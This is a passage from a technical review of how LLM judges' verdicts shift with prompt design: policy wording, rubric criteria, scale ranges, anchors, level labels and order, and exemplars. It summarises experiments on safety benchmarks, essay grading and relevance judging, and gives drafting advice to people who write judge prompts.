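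It is less clear whether the judges respond by the right amount. On the 150 clear records, people gave the same label under a strict and a lenient standard, yet the judges changed between 30% and 68% of their verdicts. This may be partly because the policies Weng and colleagues wrote differ more than the two standards the human labellers used. Even so, an editor who relaxes a policy to settle borderline cases could also change many uncontroversial labels.

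Changing the modal verb alone evidently has little effect. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" changed at most 6.1% of verdicts beyond noise, while the full switch from strict to lenient changed at least 32%. The full switch altered several things at once. The strict policy uses words such as "any" and "no exceptions" and tells the judge to choose unsafe when in doubt. The lenient policy requires violations to be clear and significant and tells the judge to lean towards safe in borderline cases. Weng and colleagues didn't vary these parts separately, so their data can't show how much of the effect came from the instruction about doubtful cases.

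Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones. That is fair for the weaker obligation, which often had less effect than moving an exception. It is too strong for the switch from strict to lenient, which had several times the effect of any equivalent rewrite.

Two smaller edits also shifted verdicts, each mostly in one direction. Putting safe conduct first moved three of the four judges significantly towards "safe". Weng and colleagues don't count this as an equivalent rewrite, since it can change which verdict the policy favours when the evidence is incomplete. They also added irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a note about its last review. Of the 43 verdicts that changed across the four judges, 35 went from safe to unsafe. A team might add a version header to a judge prompt without considering it an edit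 to the criteria.

### Twelve prompts for one safety benchmark

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) reports much larger shifts on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. A model's score is the share of its answers that a judge labels harmful. Zhang collected answers from six models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge all of them with 12 prompts. Each prompt asked for either a claim-by-claim examination or a single overall assessment, and either gave the judge an expert persona or did not. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. The table gives the share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labelled harmful.

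| Instructions | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 15.3% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 21.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Overall assessment, expert persona | 29.0% | 23.0% | 37.4% |
| Overall assessment, no persona | 31.8% | 20.3% | 37.5% |

The harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, even though the answers never changed. Most of that range appears within single rows, where only the surface wording differs. Averaged over the six models, the full range was 13.4 percentage points, and the widest range within one row was 10.8. Asking for claim-by-claim analysis or adding a persona changed the rate by only two or three points on average.

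Zhang didn't repeat any prompt to measure noise, but random flips would largely cancel out in a rate over 400 answers. Here the third wording gave the highest rate in every row, which makes this a clear directional shift. (Some of the paper's other figures are less secure. The range for another model, GLM-5, is 18.6 points in the main results and 6.4 in a check on unreadable verdicts, with no explanation of the difference.)

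It is harder to say whether the prompts were equivalent. Zhang says they all define harm as specific and actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, but nobody independently confirmed that they asked for the same judgement. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) raises the relevant objection to such experiments: if people could legitimately read two paraphrases differently, different answers aren't evidence of failure.

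The opening instructions look similar. For claim-by-claim judging without a persona, the second wording was "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness" and the third was "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". The harmful rate was 17.8% with the second wording and 35.1% with the third. If anything, "potential harmfulness" sounds broader, so someone comparing the two sentences would probably have expected the second to produce the higher rate.

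Zhang suggests that the third wording's persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", may have made the judge stricter. The persona can't be the whole explanation, because the third wording also raised the rate in prompts with no persona. Another possible cause is the longer message that carried the request and the answer. Zhang's appendix prints the opening instructions in full but only outlines that message, so a difference in how it stated the rubric is hard to rule out.

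The differences between subjects suggest that the problem lies in the rubric. Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate for requests about copyrighted text varied by 39.6 points between prompts. The next most variable subject, misinformation, varied by 5.4 points. Copyright made up a quarter of the requests, so it could account for almost ten points of the variation in the overall rate, compared with less than three points for all the other subjects combined. The shared definition of harm is easy to apply to instructions for a weapon but much harder to apply to a paraphrased book chapter, which doesn't "enable" anything in the same sense. Without a usable threshold in the rubric, the verdicts may have depended mostly on how strict the prompt sounded overall, which small differences in wording could change.

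The results for harassment didn't change across the 12 prompts, but the judge never labelled an answer in that group harmful. This doesn't show that the criterion was robust, because the models may have refused all 25 requests.

Zhang used no human labels, so the experiment shows that at least some of the prompts must be wrong about many answers, but not which ones. A team that had adopted any one of them couldn't have told from its results that a similar sentence would have doubled the rate.

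### Reversing a criterion

If a judge follows its rubric, reversing a criterion should reverse the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this on HealthBench, a benchmark written by physicians. They took 1,000 conversations with answers from two models, Gemma and Llama, and had Mistral-7B rewrite a criterion for each so that it required the opposite. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

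This seems to conflict with the strict-to-lenient result, in which judges responded strongly and almost always in the right direction. The difference is partly due to the judge Bagaria and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. In a companion test with the rubric fixed, it was also poor at telling answers apart. When Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it, the judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of 493 pairs and both wrong in 17.8%.

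The reversals themselves are another part of the explanation. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the reversals had the opposite meaning, but an answer can still satisfy both versions or neither. If a criterion requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor, and its reversal requires the answer to advise against it, an answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both, and a perfect judge would return the same verdict twice. The results fit this explanation. For Gemma's answers, the judge marked both versions as violated in 82.4% of cases and both as satisfied in 0.8%. For Llama's, the figures were 64.7% and 3.1%.

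A judge that rarely says "satisfied" would produce the same pattern. Across both versions, Qwen marked about 9% of criteria satisfied for Gemma's answers. If it had handed out those verdicts at random, without reading the criteria, the two versions would still have differed in about 17% of cases:

2 × 0.09 × 0.91 ≈ 0.16

The unrounded figures give 16.7%, and Bagaria and colleagues observed 16.8%. For Llama's answers, the same calculation gives 31%, and they observed 32.2%. The reversal rates alone provide no evidence that the judge followed the criteria, though they don't prove that it ignored them. The judge also ran at temperature 1.0, and the paper reports no repeat runs, so the size of the noise is unknown.

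The same judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, did much better on a cleaner version of the test. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 judges pairs of strictly opposite questions, such as whether a text is toxic and whether it is non-toxic. A consistent judge answers yes to one and no to the other. Qwen contradicted itself on 16.7% of items on average, ranging from 5.7% for toxicity to 32.7% for detecting whether an answer gives real help with a prohibited goal. GPT-5 averaged 5.8%.

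So the judge in the HealthBench test can usually handle a short, exact negation. It probably had trouble applying the medical rubrics, and many of the reversals probably didn't call for a different verdict. The strict-to-lenient test was also easier to pass, because the judges had a complete policy with an explicit instruction for doubtful cases, and Weng and colleagues didn't count an unchanged verdict as an error. Neither result supports a general claim about whether judges follow a change in meaning.

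### Positive and negative phrasing

Hwang and colleagues also checked whether judges lean towards yes or no regardless of the question. The Llama models leaned slightly towards yes and the OpenAI models slightly towards no, mostly by less than 2.5 percentage points. With such a lean, reversing a question changes how many texts receive each label. For example, suppose a hypothetical judge answers yes 53% of the time however the question is worded, and is given 1,000 texts, half of them toxic. Asked whether each text is toxic, it labels 530 toxic. Asked whether each is non-toxic, it labels 530 non-toxic and the other 470 toxic, which is 60 fewer toxic labels.

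Larger failures can be confined to a single task. Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory verdicts on 70.9% of the toxicity items but only 4.3% of the grammar items. The result of a polarity test on one criterion is therefore weak evidence about how the model will do on another.

Tone may have a similar effect on scores. In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o grade ten history essays with the official rubric, a version phrased in terms of strengths and a version phrased in terms of deficits. On a scale from 0 to 6, scores averaged 0.2 points above those of expert graders with the positive version and 1.2 points below them with the negative version. With the official wording, the models gave the same score as the experts about 74% of the time, more often than with either rewrite.

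Ten essays are too few to estimate the size of this effect with confidence. Pol and Xie checked equivalence with a program that measures text similarity, and such programs can give a high score to sentences that differ in an important condition. "Award a point for a clear thesis" and "withhold the point if the thesis is unclear" look alike, but a judge might treat a fairly clear thesis differently under each. The drop of 1.2 points may therefore come partly from a stricter standard and partly from tone. Either way, someone editing a rubric could lower most of the scores with a change of tone that looks harmless.

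### Drafting choices that the evidence supports

None of these experiments compared a carefully drafted criterion with a vague one while holding everything else fixed. They do show which parts of a criterion can move verdicts, and a drafter can settle those parts explicitly. Consider a criterion for the household assistant, written first in a loose form:

> The answer should avoid recommending doses of medicine without good reason.

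A judge has to decide for itself whether a single dose is enough to fail the answer, what counts as a good reason, and what to do if the case is unclear. A more explicit version could read:

> Reject the answer if it states how much of a medicine to take, unless it repeats an amount from a label that the user supplied. If you cannot tell where the amount came from, reject the answer.

The explicit version states its threshold as something the judge can find in the text. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for doing this in *PReMISE*. In their example, a judge using a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer may reward a fluent reply that invents a 60-day return window when the real limit is 30 days. To find such weaknesses, they had one model write answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and another check whether the answers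 did violate it. They then revised the criteria by, for example, replacing abstract terms with observable ones, stating when a criterion applies, and capping the score when a particular fault appears. The share of such attacks that earned a high score fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judge models barely changed.

Roy and colleagues made those edits together and kept only revisions that reduced the number of successful attacks on a development set. Their result therefore doesn't show that observable wording works by itself, or that it makes a judge less sensitive to rephrasing. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) provides more direct evidence on rephrasing. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, methods that relied on the raw text of the rubric tended to shift more than other methods when the rubric was reordered or reworded. Their disadvantage was smaller on tasks whose criteria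 were already concise and less ambiguous, though those tasks were also simpler.

The last sentence of the explicit criterion is a default rule for cases where the evidence is inconclusive, so anyone reviewing the prompt can see how those cases will be decided. The strict and lenient policies both contained such a rule, and switching between them changed verdicts far more than replacing "must not" with "should avoid" did. An editor who wants a stricter judge should therefore change the threshold or the default rather than rely on a stronger verb. Because changing the default can change many labels at once, editors should test it separately, even if it is only one sentence in a longer revision.

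Editors should also keep the polarity of the verdict fixed. If the judge has been deciding whether to reject an answer, an editor shouldn't change the question to whether the answer is acceptable just because the new wording reads more pleasantly. Version numbers, review dates and similar notes can go in a separate file that the judge never receives.

Exceptions should stay in one place in the prompt, because the experiments show that moving an exception between the rule it limits and a separate list at the top can change verdicts on clear cases. The example puts the exception in the same sentence as its rule, which makes its scope clear, but the experiments don't show that this position produces more accurate verdicts than the list. An editor who later gathers the exceptions into one list should test the new prompt as if the policy itself had changed.

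## Setting the scale: number of levels, score anchors and labels

A pointwise prompt also has to tell the judge how to report its assessment. The prompt's author chooses how many levels the scale has, what each level means, what to call the levels, and whether to list them from lowest to highest or the reverse. Someone revising the prompt can change any of these without changing the criteria, and changes to the names or the order look like formatting.

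### How many levels

A scale with more levels lets a judge record smaller differences, but it also makes the scores more sensitive to the prompt's wording, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found when they merged the coherence scores.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares scoring ranges to find which brings model scores closest to human scores. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models, all of which newer models have since replaced. The table gives the *intraclass correlation* between the average human score and the average model score. Unlike a rank correlation, it falls if the models consistently score higher or lower than people do.

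| Task | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chat answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best overall and on four of the six tasks. But it led the 0-to-100 scale by only 0.013, and with 25 items per task the individual rows are rough estimates. The result for the 0-to-10 scale may also reflect the students more than the models. The students agreed with one another least on that scale, while the models agreed with one another slightly more than on the other two. The drop among the students came almost entirely from the six men, whose agreement fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836.

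Raters could use fractions on every scale, so someone who gave 3.7 out of 5 could have given 7.4 out of 10. The study therefore compares the ranges of the scales more than how many levels they have. It does show that judges don't just multiply their scores to fit a wider range. Across the three ranges, a model's scores for the same items had an average intraclass correlation of 0.949 on toxicity but only 0.740 on chat answers.

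Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found a small advantage for finer scales. They had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each, and converted all the scores to a range of 1 to 7. Scores on the 0-to-1 and 0-to-100 scales differed from the human average by 0.44 points per sentence, compared with 0.55 for two scales with seven whole-number levels. Part of that gap probably arises because the human figure is an average over 10 or 15 people, so it can be a fraction such as 2.4, which a judge limited to whole numbers can't match.

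Changing the range can also move the average score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same 2,284 answers against the same criteria on thirteen ranges, then converted the scores to percentages. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0–10, about 10% of the scores moved by more than ten percentage points, which is more than rounding to whole numbers on the 0–5 scale could explain. Nearly half of these scores were on one benchmark, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions. The 10% figure isn't corrected for how much scores vary when the same prompt is repeated.

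The average score on a benchmark of difficult chat requests fell from 97.4% on the 0-to-5 scale to 93.3% on the 0-to-10 scale. The judge had given full marks to 78.9% of all answers on the shorter scale, so the longer one may have let it withhold a little credit. The average on mathematics problems barely changed. A team that doubles both its scale and its pass mark therefore can't assume the same answers will pass.

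None of this identifies a best number of levels. A more practical limit is how many levels the prompt's author can tell apart. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes how the language models' developers tried to define five levels for each criterion. For some criteria, the distinctions were so fine that even human experts had trouble applying them, so the developers used a yes-or-no scale instead.

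### What each level means

Very few experiments change the score anchors while keeping the scale fixed. The most direct one is in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025), which used BiGGen Bench, a collection of answers with human scores and a separate five-level rubric for each task. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both now superseded, scored the answers with all five anchors and again with some removed. Their scores matched the human scores about as well when the rubric described only scores 1 and 5 as when it described every level.

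Yamauchi and colleagues measured how well the scores correlated with human scores and how consistent they were across repeats of the same prompt. Neither measure shows whether removing an anchor makes a judge more generous, so the results don't establish that the middle anchors are unnecessary.

When the same study replaced the whole rubric with a general list of qualities, such as helpfulness and accuracy, GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments fell from 0.666 to 0.591. That edit removed the criterion along with its anchors, so the drop can't be attributed to the anchors.

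The evidence for describing the top score is stronger. Kim and colleagues tested some deliberately odd ranges, such as 6.2 to 7.2. The judge's most common score on that range was 7.0, which looks like a natural maximum but converts to only 80%. On mathematics problems, 64.8% of scores differed from the 0-to-5 result by more than ten percentage points. Adding an instruction to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent response cut this to 3.2%. Listing the permitted values without saying which responses should get the highest one cut it only to 25.4%.

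The instruction worked less well where "excellent" was harder to define. On the difficult chat requests, the share fell from 97.1% to 71.6%. Few people would choose a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, and a top anchor would have less effect on an ordinary one. Still, one sentence about a single level can move a large share of scores.

Other studies change anchors together with other parts of the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's most detailed prompts described the levels but also added scoring principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples. Agreement with people on toxicity rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompts to 0.941 with the longest, and hardly changed on sentiment. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added context and three sample essays to rubrics for school essays. When GPT-4o scored the ideas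 in one set of essays, its rank correlation with people rose from 0.474 to 0.552. Llama 3.1 70B's correlation stayed at 0.552. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues did not vary the wording of the level descriptions separately.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, isolated the effect of clearer wording in criteria rather than anchors. They divided each rubric into small criteria, found the ones on which five current judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify only those. On news summaries, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Clarifying the same number of other criteria had little effect. Yet the judges' rank correlation with human experts changed by only −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and dialogue replies, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standards Han and Kim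 had set in advance. If anchors behave like criteria, agreement among several judges isn't enough to validate a sharper anchor.

The direct evidence on anchors therefore comes from two experiments, one that removed some anchors and one that described the top score. None of these studies softened a single anchor, kept the rest of the prompt the same and counted how many scores rose and fell. Pol and Xie came closest with their positive and negative essay rubrics, but they changed the whole rubric.

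### Softening one anchor

An invented example shows why the direction of the changes matters. A team scores 100 answers to household questions from 1 to 5 and accepts those that score at least 4. Two of its anchors read:

> 4: Every claim is correct, but the answer leaves out a detail that would help the reader.
>
> 3: The main claim is correct, but a supporting claim is wrong.

An editor thinks that "every claim is correct" punishes trivial slips, and changes it to "the claims are generally correct". One of the answers rightly says that chicken thawed in the fridge can go back in the freezer, but it gives the limit for chicken left at room temperature as three hours instead of two. Under the old wording this is clearly a 3. Under the new wording it fits both anchors, so the judge may give it a 4. Suppose that happens to 12 of the 25 answers that used to score 3:

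| Score | Answers, old anchor | Answers, new anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 42 |
| 3 | 25 | 13 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

The number of accepted answers rises from 50 to 62. The ranking hardly changes, because the 12 answers that move from 3 to 4 only tie with the old 4s and pass the remaining 3s. Spearman's correlation between the old and new scores is 0.95.

Whether this matters depends on how the team uses the scores. If it ranks several systems by average score, and the 12 answers are spread evenly among them, the ranking may stay the same. If it uses the accepted answers for training, the edit has added 12 answers with a factual mistake to the previous 50 and removed none.

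A real judge might react less than this, as the agent-safety judges did to a weaker verb. But replacing "every" with "generally" also changes how much error the anchor allows. Before approving such an edit, a reviewer can look for answers that now fit the anchors on both sides of the pass mark. Overlap between other anchors affects scores but not which answers pass.

### Numbers, letters and Roman numerals

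Level names can carry meanings of their own. Two of the scales Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared have seven whole-number levels and differ only in their numbering, 1 to 7 or −3 to 3. After scores were converted to the same range, judges using −3 to 3 rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges read zero as "neutral". A judge might give a harmless sentence a 0 because it contains no toxicity, but 0 is the middle of the −3-to-3 scale and converts to 4 out of 7. If a judge gave 0 instead of −3 to one sentence in ten, its average would rise by 0.3 points. The problem shrank when longer prompts made clear what the scores meant. Among the other scales, changing the scale moved the average toxicity score by only 0.07 points.

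Li, Dou and colleagues tested more superficial changes to their five-score template. They replaced the numbers with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v, or kept the numbers and listed the levels in descending or random order. Five judge models scored four datasets at temperature zero. All five were current or recent in 2025 and have since been superseded. The table gives the share of BiGGen Bench scores that differed from those under the original prompt.

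| Judge | Letters | Roman numerals | Listed downwards | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.2% | 16.5% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% | 19.5% | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% | 28.9% | 28.6% | 26.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 25.4% | 21.8% | 31.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.5% | 33.0% | 46.2% | 34.9% |

Li, Dou and colleagues did not rerun the original prompt, so these figures include an unknown amount of random variation between runs. Most of the changes were small. With GPT-4o and a downward list, scores differed by an average of 0.29 points over all answers, or about 1.2 points for the 23.6% that changed. The effect also varied with the dataset. Roman numerals changed 28.9% of Qwen3-32B's scores on BiGGen Bench and 51.9% on a set of chat answers.

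Each judge also used some scores more than others. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers. GPT-4o favoured 4, and Mistral Small gave 4 more often than people did. The two Qwen models had weaker preferences. Changing the labels or the listing order left these distributions largely intact, except with Qwen3-8B. For the other four judges, many of the changes to individual scores must therefore have cancelled out, unlike in the example with the softened anchor. The correlation with human scores sometimes improved.

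### Listing the levels upwards or downwards

A scale with anchors resembles a multiple-choice question in which the judge picks the description that fits best. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour certain places in the list. This is hard to test because a judge may often pick the last place only because the last level is 5 and most of the answers are good.

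Their solution, *balanced permutation*, has the judge score every answer under ten orders. Five come from rotating the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (so the next is 2, 3, 4, 5, 1), and five from rotating 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 in the same way. Each score then stands in each place exactly twice. Suppose a judge ignores position and gives score s to a share πₛ of the answers. It picks any particular place with a frequency of

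Σ πₛ × 2/10 = 1/5

because the shares add up to one. However generous the judge is, each place should receive 20% of its choices, so any other result reveals a preference for position. The table shows how often six open models chose the first and last places when scoring summaries.

| Judge | First place | Last place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
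| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

On all four datasets that Xu and colleagues used, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the score listed first and Gemma-3-27B the score listed last. If these preferences hold regardless of which score is in that position, Gemma-3-27B will give higher scores when the list ascends than when it descends, and GPT-OSS-20B will do the opposite, so neither order will be neutral for every judge.

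Adding a worked reference point for each end of the scale reduced the judge's position preference by about a third. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect, and writing the levels as continuous prose made the preference about a fifth stronger.

Xu and colleagues also compared the balanced orders with a fixed upward list, running each ten times and averaging the scores. When the judge scored four answers to the same prompt, the answer with the highest average differed between the two methods on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position preference is unlikely to be the only cause, since GPT-OSS-120B had almost none and its top answer still differed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Ties may contribute, because ten runs of the same list at temperature zero will mostly return the same whole number. Two good answers can then easily tie at 4, whereas averaging over different orders can separate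 them.

The number of levels also affects this preference. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with two, three, five and nine levels and measured the preference on a scale from 0 (every place chosen equally often) to 1 (always the same place). Five of the six judges had their weakest preference at three or five levels. For Gemma-3-27B, the values were 0.172 with two levels, 0.066 with three, 0.114 with five and 0.220 with nine.

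With two levels, this measure translates directly into a directional shift. Let a be the share of answers that get the higher level when it comes first in the list, and b the share when it comes second. The judge picks the first place in a share a of the runs with the higher level first, and in a share 1 − b of the runs with the lower level first. Averaged over both orders, that is

½ + (a − b) / 2

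For two levels, the measure of preference is twice the distance of this figure from ½, which equals |a − b|. Gemma-3-27B's value of 0.172 therefore means that swapping the two levels changed the share of answers in the higher one by about 17 percentage points on average. For GPT-OSS-20B, the change was 3.5 points. If the levels were "accept" and "reject", swapping those two lines with their descriptions unchanged would have changed the acceptance rate by these amounts.

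## Choosing exemplars and reference answers

Prompt writers can add exemplars or a reference answer to the question to show the judge what a score means, as well as describing it. An exemplar's content illustrates the standard, as the storage advice does in the egg example. Its label also makes the judge more likely to repeat that verdict, whatever the content.

For a judge that answers yes or no, this second effect resembles a change of pass mark. The judge computes a number for "yes" and another for "no", and returns the word with the higher number. Let m be the "yes" number minus the "no" number for one answer. If a set of mostly accepted exemplars raises this margin by the same amount b for every answer, the judge accepts when

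m + b > 0

If exemplars raise the judge's margin by b, they turn narrow rejections, those with a margin between −b and 0, into acceptances. Exemplars that lower the margin would turn narrow acceptances into rejections. The number of verdicts that change can differ a lot between the two cases, because a test set may contain many narrow rejections and few narrow acceptances.

### The share of accepted exemplars

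Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the balance of acceptances and rejections among the exemplars affects a judge's verdicts. A video model answered questions about short clips, and Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each answer matched the correct one. The judge received four exemplars, each with a question, the correct answer, a model's answer and a verdict. One set of exemplars had one acceptance, two sets had two and one set had three. Ahmad and colleagues used every set to judge the same 200 answers from each of two datasets, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Two people labelled the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the roughly 15% on which they disagreed.

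| Dataset | Accepted exemplars | Judge accepts | People accept | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 | 69.5% |
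| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 | 63.0% |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 | 70.5% |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 | 67.5% |

The judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate when the exemplars were balanced or mostly rejections. When they were mostly acceptances, it exceeded the human rate by 29.5 points on NExT-QA and 19.5 points on MSVD-QA.

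Percentage agreement, which can be calculated from the error counts, barely reflects this shift. On both datasets, the judge agreed with people more often with the acceptance-heavy set than with one balanced set, and less often than with the other. Its kappa on NExT-QA with the acceptance-heavy set was 0.195, also between the values for the two balanced sets. A team that looked only at agreement would have had no reason to reject a set of exemplars that added almost 60 acceptances per 200 answers. Agreement was poor throughout, however, so the experiment shows that a large shift toward acceptance can occur while agreement stays steady, but it doesn't show that this can happen when agreement is high.

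The evidence comes from one small judge released in 2024 and, in effect, one acceptance-heavy set of exemplars, since Ahmad and colleagues used the same four on both datasets. That set also had two questions about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had the reverse. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this difference can't explain the jump, because measured accuracy varied by only about nine points between question types. But that figure is for the questions being judged, so it is weak evidence about the effect of using a different type of exemplar.

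Prompts with a single exemplar give somewhat better evidence. Over the full test sets, acceptance rates averaged 5.1 points (NExT-QA) and 7.4 points (MSVD-QA) higher for the two prompts with an accepted exemplar than for the two with a rejected one. Because each average covers only two exemplars, these results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that exemplars can raise a judge's acceptance rate but not lower it, at least within the range they tested. They suggest that the judge already tends to accept, so accepted exemplars strengthen this tendency while rejected ones only cancel it. Their balanced sets don't show such a tendency, since three of the four results fall slightly below the human rate. Unequal numbers of narrow rejections and narrow acceptances could also produce the asymmetry, but they didn't record the margins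 needed to check this. They also tested only one rejection-heavy set, which is too little to show that rejected exemplars are harmless.

### Variation between draws

Two exemplars with the same label can affect a judge differently. Ahmad and colleagues drew five exemplars at random and ran the whole NExT-QA test set with each, one at a time. The judge accepted between 53.1% and 71.2% of answers, depending on the exemplar, and between 65.0% and 78.7% on MSVD-QA. If they had used only the first draw, they would have reported that an exemplar raises measured accuracy on NExT-QA by 16.1 points. The average gain over five draws was 5.9 points, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

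Some of this variation may come from the video model, which received the same exemplars and could have phrased its answers differently. Li, Dou and colleagues report a case from practice in which only the judge received an exemplar. They began their research on scoring after they added one 4-point answer to the judge's prompt for a financial assistant and the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

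The range between draws shrank to 4.2 points on NExT-QA and 2.1 on MSVD-QA when each prompt had four exemplars and the acceptance-heavy set was excluded. A larger set probably averages out the peculiarities of each exemplar, but it does not help if most of the exemplars have the same label.

### Number, order and selection

Adding exemplars doesn't reliably make a judge better. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, tested whether a judge could replace one of several human annotators without lowering their agreement by more than a small margin. Across 201 combinations of judge and dataset, judges passed in 35.3% of cases with exemplars and 37.3% without. Exemplars had opposite effects on different judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 80% of its datasets with exemplars and 65% without, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 29% with and 41% without. Using more exemplars helped on only some datasets.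 *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) also found no significant improvement from adding one example per label, even though human raters agreed on the examples.

Exemplars seem more useful when they concern the same question as the answers being judged. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade passages for relevance to a search query, and gave it 0, 16 or 64 passages that trained assessors had graded for that query. On five collections of short passages, average chance-corrected agreement with the assessors rose from 0.55 with no graded passages to 0.61 with 16 and 0.69 with 64. On two collections of longer documents, agreement barely changed.

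Agichtein and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the passages, using a related system in which Claude Opus 5.5 writes short grading programs for each query. Sixteen graded passages raised agreement by 0.10 to 0.17, and more than half of that gain came from the first four, one for each grade. Three passages from the top of a keyword search changed agreement by at most 0.03, probably because they didn't cover every grade. Without graded passages, the programs gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that people had given the highest, and with them to less than 9%. Although these programs aren't judges, both start from guidelines that leave the boundaries between grades unclear, and an exemplar for each grade helps to locate them.

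The last exemplar can have extra influence on the grade. In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) had six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade 72 English exam essays using 118 prompts that varied the exemplars and their order. Yoshida's regression implies that, when the mix of exemplar scores stays the same, ending on a high-scoring essay instead of a low-scoring one raises the grade given by the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 by about 0.4 points out of 5. The effect was below 0.1 points for every GPT-4 version.

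Those models are long superseded, but *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) reports the same pattern with Llama 3.3 70B. The model graded more harshly when exemplars were listed from best to worst, and more generously when they were listed from worst to best. The effect appeared in trial runs, and the paper doesn't report its size.

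Some systems choose new exemplars for each item by searching for the most similar cases. Kubesch and colleagues tried this with a judge that guessed each exemplar's grade before learning the correct one, and the judge's grades drifted towards those of the latest exemplars. Its grades were steadier with a fixed set of one excellent, one average and one failed essay. When the exemplars served only as background text, the single most similar essay did about as well as the fixed set, with 30.8% of final grades matching the human grade, compared with 28.0% for the fixed set. Similarity search also changes the mix of labels from one item to the next, so the judge can be stricter with one answer than with another that is equally good.

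The explanations attached to exemplars may matter too. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) found that GPT-4o's ratings became more consistent between runs with more exemplars, but only if the exemplars included a model-written explanation of the verdict.

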